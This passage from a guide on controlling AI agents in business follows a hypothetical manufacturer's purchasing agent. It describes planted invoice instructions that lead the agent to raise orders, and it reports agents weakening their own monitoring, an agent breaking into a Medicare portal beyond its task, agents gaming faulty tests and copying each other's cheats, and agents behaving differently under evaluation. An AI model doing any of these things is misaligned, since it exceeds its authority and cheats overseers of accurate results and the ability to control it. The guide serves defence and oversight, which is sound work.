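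Automated checks miss some unauthorised actions because the user's request doesn't state its limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checks in three coding agents on actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Claude Code's check approved 54% of them, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. In one case, a user asked for old experiment files to be deleted without limiting the request to their own files, and the agent started deleting a colleague's.

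This was typical, as 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For those actions, adding a sentence stating the rules cut misses from 67–92% to 8–26%. Stronger checking models gave no consistent improvement. The researchers took the added sentences from the test's answer key, so an organisation that writes its own rules will probably do less well. Yang and colleagues' results are compatible with Anthropic's 89%, because a model can recognise an obviously destructive command without being told anything about the firm but can't enforce a limit that nobody has written down.

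A checker can also gain independence by looking at different evidence. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what it does, and gives the record to a model that allows the result or rolls it back. A checker can't tell from the text of a harmless-looking command that the script it starts will delete source files. When the researchers hid harmful actions inside tools in this way, the actions got past their system in 7.8% of tasks, and past each of the six existing systems they compared in at least 35.3%. The method suits changes to the manufacturer's records, but it can't roll back an email that a supplier has already received.

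The manufacturer could reasonably rely on the warehouse-scan check for order corrections and have a person approve price rises. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Given how its testers performed, that advice makes sense only if reviewers have fewer requests, more time and better evidence than the testers had.

### Small steps that add up

Approval rules usually apply to one action at a time. Suppose the bracket supplier puts its planted text in 25 invoices a week, and each one leads the agent to raise an order by £120. Each increase is below the £250 limit, so none needs approval. In the weekly batch, each payment matches its order because the agent has already raised the order. The firm loses £3,000 a week, or £156,000 a year.

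A running total would stop this. The finance system could require approval for any correction that would take the month's total in one supplier's favour above £500. The fifth correction would bring the total to £600, so the agent would have to stop at £480. The firm would also need a total across all suppliers in case a fraudster used several accounts.

Totals don't help when the steps are of different kinds. For example, a fraudster's email might get the agent to change a supplier's phone number, which needs no approval. Three weeks later, a letter asks the firm to pay that supplier into a new bank account. An employee follows procedure and rings the number on file. The fraudster answers and confirms the new account. The employee's check on the consequential action fails because the agent had already changed the number without approval.

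Hossain and colleagues studied this kind of failure. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine. Their monitoring software tracks what each file came from, and it detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It detected 16 without its memory of those steps, and 51 with incomplete records of the agent's actions.

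People found these violations harder to judge even with the evidence on screen. Reviewers who saw the statement of consequences still approved 22 of 80. When the violation involved a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30, the same number as reviewers who saw only the log.

The manufacturer can close the phone-number gap with a specific rule, such as never confirming a new bank account through contact details that changed in the past 90 days. But someone has to anticipate that combination, and the six actions in the table already make 15 pairs.

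## Monitoring, stopping and undoing what an agent does

Some harmful actions will get past both the permission checks and the reviewers. The damage depends on how soon the firm notices them and stops the agent, and on how much of it staff can repair.

### A Monday with a faulty agent

Suppose the vendor updates the manufacturer's purchasing agent over a weekend, and the new version treats the invoice as correct whenever it differs from the delivery note. On Monday the agent starts increasing orders to match what suppliers have billed. It makes six wrong corrections an hour, each worth £120.

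| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent starts making wrong corrections |
| 15:00 | A warehouse employee notices orders that show more goods than arrived, and tells the purchasing team |
| 16:00 | The team finds out who is responsible for the agent |
| 17:00 | That person reaches the vendor, which switches the agent off |

The firm took six hours to detect the fault and two more to stop the agent. If staff can't undo any of the corrections, then:

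loss = harmful actions per hour × cost of each × (hours to detect + hours to stop)

6 × £120 × (6 + 2) = £5,760

These invented figures show how the loss varies with each factor:

| Change | Wrong corrections per hour | Cost of each | Time to detect | Time to stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | £120 | 6 hours | 2 hours | £5,760 |
| The finance system accepts only four corrections an hour, right or wrong | 3 | £120 | 6 hours | 2 hours | £2,880 |
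| The firm lowers the limit on each correction | 6 | £80 | 6 hours | 2 hours | £3,840 |
| An automatic alert warns the agent's owner | 6 | £120 | 45 minutes | 2 hours | £1,980 |
| Purchasing staff can switch the agent off themselves | 6 | £120 | 6 hours | 5 minutes | £4,380 |
| The firm has both the alert and the switch | 6 | £120 | 45 minutes | 5 minutes | £600 |
| The fault starts at 17:00 on a Friday | 6 | £120 | 64 hours | 2 hours | £47,520 |

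The alert saves more than the switch because detection took up most of the eight hours. Once the firm has the alert, most of the remaining loss comes from the time it takes to stop the agent, and the switch cuts that loss by more than two-thirds. The Friday figure assumes enough invoices are waiting to keep the agent running all weekend.

A slow fault can cost more than a fast one if nobody finds it, as with the bracket supplier's false invoices. A monthly stock count would limit the loss from those invoices to about £13,000, instead of £156,000 over a year.

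### An inventory with named owners

The purchasing team spent an hour that Monday finding out whom to call. An inventory of agents would have saved most of that time. The firm could build it on the central register of agents' identities that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend. The agencies also advise regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running. The firm needs those comparisons to find agents that employees have set up without telling anyone.

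The purchasing agent's entry might name an owner in the purchasing department and a deputy for holidays. It would also list every system the agent can enter, every credential it uses, its current version and the steps for switching it off. The owner needs the authority to stop the agent without asking anyone first. If the entry lists only "IT department" as the owner, someone still has to find a person willing to decide.

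When an agent's owner changes jobs, the firm should assign the agent to someone else or retire it. Otherwise an agent from a finished project can keep its access for years, with nobody watching what it does.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

To repair Monday's damage, staff need to know which orders the agent changed and what they contained before. Each log entry should give the time, the agent's identity, the email or person that prompted the task, and the values before and after the change. Staff can't restore the original quantity from an entry that reads only "order corrected". The agencies also recommend recording which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved.

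The finance system should write the log entry itself when it carries out the request, because a model can report that it checked a delivery note it never opened. The entry should go to a store that the agent's credentials don't give it access to. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. They also suggest that several independent monitoring systems compare an agent's reports with the system logs. If the purchasing agent reports that it matched 40 invoices but the finance system shows only 31 lookups, the owner has reason to investigate.

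In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A firm should therefore keep its logging software and alert settings on systems its agents have no permission to change.

Full logs can be hard to use. The agencies warn that agents produce very large, often repetitive logs, and that some tools act outside the monitored area. The manufacturer could keep a short record of every action for several years, and the full text that the model read and wrote for a few weeks. Both contain confidential prices, so the firm has to restrict who can read them.

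### Alerts and false alarms

The agencies recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with fixed rules or with its normal pattern, and sending an alert or pausing the agent when something looks unusual. Suppose the purchasing agent normally makes two corrections an hour, but on the faulty Monday it makes eight an hour, six of them wrong. If the system alerts the owner at the sixth correction in any clock hour, the owner hears after about 45 minutes.

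An alert at the fourth correction would arrive 15 minutes sooner and save £180. But it would also produce more false alarms, because ordinary corrections don't arrive evenly. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events with a steady average rate, then for an average of two an hour:

P(six or more in an hour) ≈ 1.7%

P(four or more in an hour) ≈ 14.3%

Over eight-hour working days, the alert at six would raise a false alarm about once every seven or eight days. The alert at four would raise more than one a day, and the owner might soon stop paying attention to it, as tired reviewers do with approval requests. The alert at six is probably the better choice here.

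Counting corrections wouldn't catch the bracket supplier, whose 25 false invoices a week add less than one correction an hour. Blocked actions are another useful signal. The agencies advise prioritising cases in which a safeguard stopped the agent or a reviewer refused its request. If the purchasing agent tries to change a bank account number and the finance system blocks the change, the firm loses nothing, but the attempt suggests that the agent has read a planted instruction in an email that other agents may also have received.

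### Spending limits and separation

A limit in the finance system works at any hour, while an alert does little good if nobody is there to read it, as may happen overnight or at a weekend. Limiting the number of corrections per hour slows the damage but also slows ordinary work. On the faulty Monday, a limit of four an hour would let through only about one of the two genuine corrections each hour.

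A spending cap sets a maximum loss. Suppose genuine upward corrections never total more than £1,000 a day. The finance system could refuse any correction that would take the total above £1,500 until the owner has investigated. The fault that started on Friday evening would then cost at most £1,500 instead of £47,520. The cap has to stay in force until a person lifts it. If it reset every midnight, the agent could reach it on Friday, Saturday, Sunday and Monday, for a loss of up to £6,000.

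Firms can also limit the number of steps in a job. In an example from the agencies, a small flaw makes several agents keep replanning and handing each other unclear tasks until they strain the system. If the purchasing agent normally matches an invoice in eight steps, the harness could stop any job that reaches forty and send it to an employee.

The same example also shows why containment matters, because some agents begin producing false results that other agents accept as true. This could happen at the manufacturer if a stock-planning agent relied on the purchasing agent's records. If the records showed 440 brackets when only 400 had arrived, the planning agent would reorder too late and the production line would run out of brackets.

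The firm could have the planning agent use warehouse scans instead. It could also give the two agents separate credentials and storage, so that an attacker who took over one couldn't use it to enter the other's systems. The agencies recommend keeping high-risk agents in separate domains. But separation makes it harder for agents to share information, and sharing it may be part of why the firm wanted several agents.

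### Switching an agent off

Stopping the harness doesn't stop everything the agent has started. Scheduled emails may still go out, and any helper agents it created may keep running. Anyone who has copied the agent's credentials can still use them.

The manufacturer can revoke the agent's credentials without waiting for the vendor. The finance system will refuse every new request, but the agent can still send email if the mail system uses a different key. To shut the agent down completely, staff need to revoke every credential in its register entry, stop the harness and helper agents, and cancel any queued work. They could write a single command that does all of this and keep it where the agent can't change it.

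A sudden stop can leave a job half done, for instance with an order changed but no payment drafted. Staff then need a list of unfinished jobs so they can complete or reverse each one. The agencies also recommend automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. On the faulty Monday, the alert could have removed the agent's permission to correct orders but left it able to sort incoming invoices.

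Managers may hesitate to stop an agent if nobody else can do its work. The manufacturer could decide in advance which suppliers it must pay on time and which can wait two days, and make sure employees still know how to match invoices by hand.

Many organisations seem not to have worked out how they would shut an AI system down. *AI adoption outpaces governance, creating risks for businesses* (SC Media, 2026) reports a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, in which 56% of respondents were unsure how long a shutdown would take during a security incident. This is better evidence of poor preparation than of slow shutdowns, though some respondents may not have known about a procedure that their colleagues had ready. The question covered AI systems in general, not just agents, and SC Media does not give the sample size.

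### What staff can undo

Switching the agent off at 17:00 doesn't reverse the 48 wrong corrections it has already made. If the weekly payments go out on Thursday, staff have three days to restore the orders, and the fault costs the firm a few hours' wages. If they had gone out at 16:00 on Monday, 42 of the corrections would already have led to overpayments totalling £5,040.

| Effect | What staff can do | What the firm may not get back |
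|---|---|---|
| Wrong order quantity | Restore the old value from the log | Nothing, if no payment has gone out |
| Overpayment to an honest supplier | Ask for a refund or credit | Staff time |
| Payment to a fraudster | Ask the bank to recall it | The money, if the fraudster has already moved it |
| One supplier's prices emailed to another | Ask the recipient to delete the email | The secrecy of the prices |
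| Acceptance of a price rise | Negotiate, or dispute whether the email was binding | The old price |
| Deleted supplier record | Restore it from a backup | Changes made since the backup |

A firm can restore its own records without anyone else's permission, but to undo a payment or a sent email it depends on a bank or a supplier, which may be unable or unwilling to help.

Delaying an action can keep it reversible for longer. For example, the mail system could hold the agent's messages before sending them, so that staff can delete bad ones. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to detect the problem and stop the agent. If an alert comes after 45 minutes and the switch takes another five minutes to stop the agent, holding emails for ten minutes would let staff block few of the bad ones, but holding them for an hour would let staff block them all.

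If staff restored the whole purchasing database to its state at 08:59 on Monday, they would also erase the agent's correct changes and everything employees had entered that day. They can avoid this by reversing the 48 corrections one by one, provided the log contains the old values.

Staff also have to fix the agent before they restart it. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to one known to work. That would undo a bad update, but it would not remove a planted instruction that the agent had saved in its notes. Staff would also have to clear the notes, or the restarted agent could repeat the mistake.

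### Backups and the Swedish television series

A backup doesn't help if the same fault destroys it, as happened at PocketOS. The manufacturer should keep its backups under a separate account that none of the agent's credentials can access.

How much the firm can recover also depends on the age of its backups. If it backs up the supplier records at 02:00 and the agent deletes them at 15:00, staff lose 13 hours of changes. If the firm keeps each backup for 30 days and finds a fault 40 days after the agent introduced it, every backup it still has contains the fault.

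In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, after losing the finished edit about a month before the premiere. Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026) summarised the first report, from the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources blamed an AI agent that the production company had given access to the server. They said the edit, hundreds of days of work, could not be recovered. TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. The same day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the claim about AI as disputed.

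TV4 then investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The channel's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the show could be edited again, but the premiere moved to 2027. The earlier claim of AI involvement came from unnamed sources, and TV4's finding comes from its own investigation, so the case is not good evidence of what AI agents do.

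It is still a useful example of a failed backup. Priestley does not report whether the copy was missing, out of date, unreadable or deleted too. Keeping the raw footage saved the series but not the editing. Similarly, a firm that kept its suppliers' original invoices but lost its purchasing records would have to match every invoice again. The only way to know that a backup works is to restore it, so the manufacturer should do this regularly on a spare system and time how long it takes.

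### The Medicare portal breach

Sometimes an agent harms an organisation that doesn't run it and can't switch it off. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from documents released by the Australian government.

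The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the portal, run by the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, or that it had deleted anything.

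| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

Much of the delay came before OpenAI detected the breach. It found the breach by reviewing billions of past agent runs, so it evidently had records of what the agent had done but no alert that led it to act in June. After finding the breach, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia.

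It sent that message to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it "should have handled our response better".

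The formula for the purchasing agent's losses doesn't fit this case well, because the agent wasn't repeating a harmful action for 88 days. But Services Australia couldn't fix the weakness until it knew about it, and in the meantime someone else could have found and exploited it. Earlier notice would have shortened that period of risk, even though the agent had already finished its task.

The manufacturer could face a smaller version of this problem if its agent emailed one supplier's prices to another. The firm should know whom to contact at each supplier, and which of its staff can decide to tell them before the investigation is complete. In its first message, it can say what it knows and when it will send more. It should also telephone, since an email to a general inbox may sit unread over a weekend.

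### Practising the response

An incident response plan sets out who stops the agent, who preserves the logs, who repairs the damage and who informs the people affected. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Incident Response* (2026) argues that traditional plans fail for autonomous AI. A plan written for a stolen password, for example, might tell staff to lock the account and look for an intruder. If a purchasing agent is hijacked, they may find no intruder, only a supplier's email and a long series of valid requests.

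The agencies recommend testing the plan as well as writing it, but ISACA found that 71% of organisations had not run AI incident response exercises (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*).

The manufacturer could run an exercise on a copy of its purchasing system, introducing a wrong correction without warning the team and timing how long staff take to notice it, find the owner, revoke the credentials and restore the order. These times would replace the guesses in the loss formula. Staff will probably respond more slowly at 17:00 on a Friday than at 11:00 on a Tuesday, so the firm should test both and use the slower time to set its spending cap.

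## Testing an agent and deciding whether to release it

Before the agent handles live orders, testers can run it on the manufacturer's copy of the purchasing system, the same copy used in the response exercise, and count how often it goes wrong. Somebody then has to decide whether the results are good enough to release the agent.

### What the decision needs

The firm first has to write down the agent's job. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent framework for evaluating agents in companies, recommends listing the tasks an agent supports, the tasks it must not do, its data and tools, its users and its owner. The purchasing agent's job is to match invoices, correct quantities by up to £250 and draft payments, but not to agree prices or answer complaints. Without such a list, testers can't tell whether an agent that apologised to an angry supplier did well or overstepped.

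Testers then write threat scenarios, which are concrete ways the job could go wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise including cases beyond the agent's usual training conditions. Sure adds cases with stale data, conflicting policies and missing approvals. For the purchasing agent, a scenario might be an order with two contradictory delivery notes, or an email with a planted bank account number. Each scenario needs an expected result, which is sometimes that the agent stops and asks an employee.

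Testers should run the agent through these scenarios in an isolated copy of the firm's systems, with credentials that don't work anywhere else. They can also introduce faults there on purpose. Reid and colleagues suggest delayed responses, corrupted outputs and tools that contradict each other. For instance, if the delivery-note lookup returns nothing, the agent should not assume that the goods arrived.

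Prepared scenarios only cover what the testers thought of. In adversarial tests, also called red teaming, people try to make the agent misbehave, changing their approach each time it refuses. The agencies also recommend sampling several responses to the same prompt and repeating tests with different tools and levels of autonomy. An agent that behaves well with read-only tools may misbehave once it can run code.

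The firm should set its pass criteria before anyone sees a result, or the project team can set the pass mark at whatever the agent scored. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes recording how quickly the safeguards detect each problem, whether they contain it and how much harm remains, then combining the results into a "Risk Coverage Score". A combined score is useful for comparing versions, but it can hide a serious failure, because an agent could score well even if it passed 99 scenarios and paid a fraudster in the hundredth. The manufacturer would do better to name a few scenarios that the agent must pass whatever its score elsewhere.

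A named person needs the authority to refuse release. Sure lists approval, restriction, repair and rejection among the possible outcomes. The project manager is a poor choice because a refusal would count as their own failure.

### From capabilities to controls

A firm with fifty agents can't easily draw up a separate list of risks and tests for each one. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* argues that a full assessment for every deployment and configuration change doesn't scale. The agency instead proposes the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, which Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) set out in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. IMDA's national framework refers organisations to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

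A capability is an action the agent can take by itself with the tools it has. An agent with access to a terminal but no permission to run commands lacks the capability to execute code. Khoo and colleagues classify agents by capability rather than by tool because dozens of tools do the same job and one tool may do many different jobs.

The development team identifies the agent's capabilities from a standard list and looks up the matching entries in a register of 46 risks. Other entries apply whatever the agent can do, because those risks come from its components, such as its memory, or its design, such as its access controls. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood in its own setting. If both scores reach the organisation's thresholds, the team must adopt controls. The register grades controls as compulsory, standard (the team may adapt them) or best practice for high-risk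 systems. The team then judges whether the residual risk is acceptable.

Here is part of the result for the purchasing agent. The risks and controls come from the register, and the scores are invented.

| Capability | Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File and data management | Planted instructions in files or data | 4 | 5 | Block outside files until a scan clears them |
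| File and data management | Unintended overwriting or deletion | 4 | 3 | Keep earlier versions; require approval for destructive changes |
| Business transactions | Unauthorised transactions | 5 | 3 | Let the agent only propose transactions, and execute them through a separate system |
| Official communication | Inaccurate promises | 4 | 3 | Use templates; require approval on sensitive matters |
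| File and data management | Database overload | 2 | 2 | Limit the rate of queries |

With both thresholds at 3, the first four risks need controls and database overload doesn't.

Khoo and colleagues work through the example of a hypothetical research assistant that searches the web, to which 38 risks apply. Setting thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood leaves ten risks, with 17 associated controls. If the manufacturer copied those thresholds, it would drop three of its four risks, including unauthorised transactions, which has the highest possible impact score. Because a risk must meet both thresholds, the rule can discard one that is severe but unlikely while keeping one that is less serious but more likely. The manufacturer could fix this by treating every risk with an impact score of 5 as relevant.

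The scores also depend on who assigns them. Even the published example is inconsistent. Its main text counts unsanitised inputs in the system instructions among the ten relevant risks, but its detailed assessment gives that risk 2 for impact and 1 for likelihood. Khoo and colleagues report no empirical evaluation of the framework so far. The framework gives a team a good list of what to test and control, but the team still has to measure how often the agent fails.

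### What a clean test proves

Suppose the manufacturer plans to use the agent at all its sites, where it would process 2,000 invoices a day. Testers run 300 invoices through the isolated copy and find no mistakes.

If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

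(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

An agent with a higher failure rate would have made at least one mistake in more than 95% of such tests. The true rate may be far below 1%, but 300 clean runs can't rule 1% out, and at 2,000 invoices a day that means 20 failures daily. A handy approximation for the bound is 3/*n*:

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
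| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 0.2, or one every five days |

The longest test equals 15 days of the firm's entire invoice volume.

One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. The team may then be tempted to make a small adjustment and rerun the test. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of a clean test, so if the adjustments change nothing, it has roughly an even chance of at least one clean test in 14 attempts. The pass criteria should therefore limit the number of attempts and require fresh invoices for each one.

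The firm needs 30,000 runs only for decisions that the model alone makes, such as whether a badly scanned delivery note matches an order. The finance system blocks changes to bank account numbers with an ordinary rule that gives the same answer every time, so testers can check each route to the record just a few times. Moving a decision from the model into ordinary software therefore saves a lot of testing.

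### How real use breaks the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 invoices come in only 30 layouts, and the agent treats all invoices with the same layout alike, the test counts as closer to 30 independent runs, and the upper bound rises to almost 10%. Failures can also cluster in use. Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw can repeat across every copy of an agent. An average of 20 failures a day could mean none for 99 days and 2,000 on the hundredth.

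The test invoices must also resemble the real ones. Invoices from last spring won't include new suppliers or the year-end rush. The 1% bound doesn't apply to fraudulent emails, however many ordinary invoices the testers run.

Testers also have to recognise failures. If they catch only half, 300 apparently clean runs support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate, not 1%. Many firms use another AI model to grade the results, which again raises the problem of shared blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The manufacturer could have employees grade a sample by hand, and add known mistakes to the results to see how many the grading model finds.

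### Why assessors refuse, or narrow the task

All of this assumes that the firm can say what the agent's task is, which it often can't for a general-purpose agent. According to Reid and colleagues, conventional risk assessment requires an organisation to list each activity in full and assess it before deployment. An assessor can do that for matching invoices. But suppose the manufacturer wants a "digital worker" that keeps the factory supplied at a reasonable cost. It might reschedule deliveries, look for new suppliers, or do something nobody has thought of, and it might act differently the next time in the same situation.

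Reid and colleagues see two common outcomes. Either assessors refuse to authorise behaviour they can't characterise, so the agent remains an experiment, or the project team cuts back the agent's tools and tasks until the job fits the old form, which makes the agent safer but rules out many of the uses that made it attractive. Their report draws on consultations with a selection of firms and gives no count of how often either happens.

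A refusal may well be correct, because an assessor who can't put a limit on the loss has little basis for approving the digital worker. In some cases, though, the firm can limit the loss without listing the activities. If the digital worker can't release payments and can't commit more than £1,500 a day, those limits also apply to activities nobody foresaw. They do little about emails, which staff can't take back.

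Reid and colleagues raise two other possibilities. People could approve each of the agent's plans instead of approving the agent once, but this returns the work to reviewers, who tire, and an agent's actions don't always match its stated plan. Or the firm could treat the agent like an apprentice and let evidence of its fitness build up over time. They point out that an organisation can't sanction an agent or hold it answerable as it could an apprentice. An agent can also change overnight, unlike an apprentice, if a vendor replaces its model.

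### When the tested agent is not the one at work

The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. One reason they give is that designers optimise agents for performance on key tests. This can happen without anything like a human motive, because an isolated copy full of round amounts and companies called "Test Supplier 4" gives the model different input from a real mailbox, and different input can produce different behaviour. If it does, even 30,000 runs without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate only under test conditions.

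The agencies give no measured rates for this effect, but they suggest varying when tests run and whether other agents are present. The manufacturer could also replay real emails with their original names and odd amounts, then compare the results with live use. If the agent corrected 5% of orders in the test and 9% of similar orders in live use, the manufacturer should find out why before giving the agent more work.

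Updates cause a simpler version of the same problem. Khan and colleagues describe a "static guardrail problem", in which people assume that a system will stay as it was when it was certified. The manufacturer's faults on Monday began with a vendor's weekend update. A new tool or an edited instruction can also change an agent's behaviour. So can a note that the agent saves for itself, which doesn't come with a new version number.

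The contract could require the vendor to give notice of updates and let the firm stay on the tested version for a while. But repeating the full test after every change may be impractical. If each run cost 10p, for example, 30,000 runs would cost £3,000, which the firm might accept for a new model but not for each small edit to the instructions. A sensible compromise is to run the must-pass scenarios after every change and the full test only for new models. ARC helps when tools change, because the team can reassess only the capabilities that changed. It helps less with a new model, which may affect everything the agent does.

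### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testing agents one at a time also misses behaviour that appears only when they work together. Reid and colleagues advise testing the whole system, starting with a few agents in an isolated environment and adding more as confidence grows. Some of the clearest evidence for this advice comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

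Vaid ran 17 experiments on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, fixing each design in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test whose expected answer was wrong, so correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

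Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check had labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the opening round, 33% of team agents cheated, even though the shared file was still empty and gave them no example of cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and were not given the sentence.

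Cheats spread even when they were caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before any acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for one labelled "accepted".

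Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. When honest agents gave no warnings, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The label experiments are the strongest part of the study, because Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only the file's description of it. It is less certain how widely the results apply, because every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and never cheated.

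Nobody has shown that invoice agents behave this way, but the manufacturer could test for it. Suppose several purchasing agents share a file of completed invoices, and the finance system marks an invoice "accepted" whenever it matches the order. An agent can pass that check by changing the order to match a false invoice. Testers could plant one invoice accepted this way in the shared file and count how many agents do the same. The firm should also follow Vaid's suggestion and mark work as accepted only after it passes a check that the agents can't see, such as the warehouse scan.

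### Staged deployment

Since no test before release can settle all this, the agencies recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand and when to pull back. They don't set numerical thresholds. The manufacturer's plan might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to advance | Trigger for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
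| Isolated copy | Processes old invoices | Success in every must-pass scenario and 300 clean runs | Any failure in a must-pass scenario |
| Shadow running | Reads live invoices but writes its answers to the copy, while employees do the real work | 3,000 invoices with no harmful error | Clearly worse results than in the isolated copy |
| Supervised pilot | Corrects orders for forty small suppliers, and an employee checks each change | A stock count with no surprises, and reviewers who catch planted errors | A wrong correction that the reviewer missed |
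| Limited autonomy | Makes small corrections alone for one team, under a daily cap | Two more clean stock counts and a successful shutdown drill | A vendor update, or a total that reaches the cap |
| Wide deployment | Works for several teams | Continued monitoring | The same error in two teams |

Shadow running takes little extra work, since employees are processing the invoices anyway and the firm only has to investigate disagreements. It also uses real emails, which reduces the worry about artificial tests. But at this stage no supplier replies to the agent's messages and no other agent relies on its records, so some problems will show up only in the pilot.

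The failure-rate calculation can help set the pace. Suppose each failure costs £120 and the firm will tolerate an average loss of £60 a day. Using 3/*n* as the upper bound:

invoices allowed per day = £60 ÷ (£120 × 3/n) = n/6

After 300 runs without a failure, the agent may process 50 invoices a day. After 3,000 it may process 500, and after 12,000 it may process the full 2,000. If the firm recalculated the limit every evening and never found a failure, the limit would rise from 50 to 2,000 in about 24 working days.

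That would be too fast, because the firm wouldn't know each evening whether the day's work was clean. It discovers the bracket supplier's false invoices only at the monthly stock count, so it can't count them as clean runs before then. The firm should therefore wait for the results of its slowest check before moving to the next stage. It does have to learn some things from live use, and small stages limit the damage from mistakes.

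A good record can also lead reviewers to check an agent's work less carefully. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from the country's digital ministry, links automation bias to systems that have been reliable in the past. If reviewers stop looking closely during the pilot, the firm will count unchecked changes as clean runs, so the plan tests reviewers with planted errors.

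The firm must also be able to return the agent to an earlier stage. When a vendor update moves the agent from limited autonomy back to the supervised pilot, employees must again check every correction for the forty small suppliers and process all other invoices by hand. The firm therefore can't move all these employees to other jobs as soon as the agent seems reliable.

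## The argument for controls first, premise by premise

The manufacturer's staged plan takes months, during which employees keep matching invoices that the agent could have matched. Somebody in the firm will ask whether the wait is worth it. The published advice is largely consistent on which controls an agent needs, but varies on how much an organisation may do before those controls work.

### Three positions on timing

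The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries give the strictest advice. In their guidance of 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. An appendix lists what an organisation needs before it starts, including strong authentication, credentials that expire when the job ends, a threat model and an incident response plan that staff regularly test. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is needed, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

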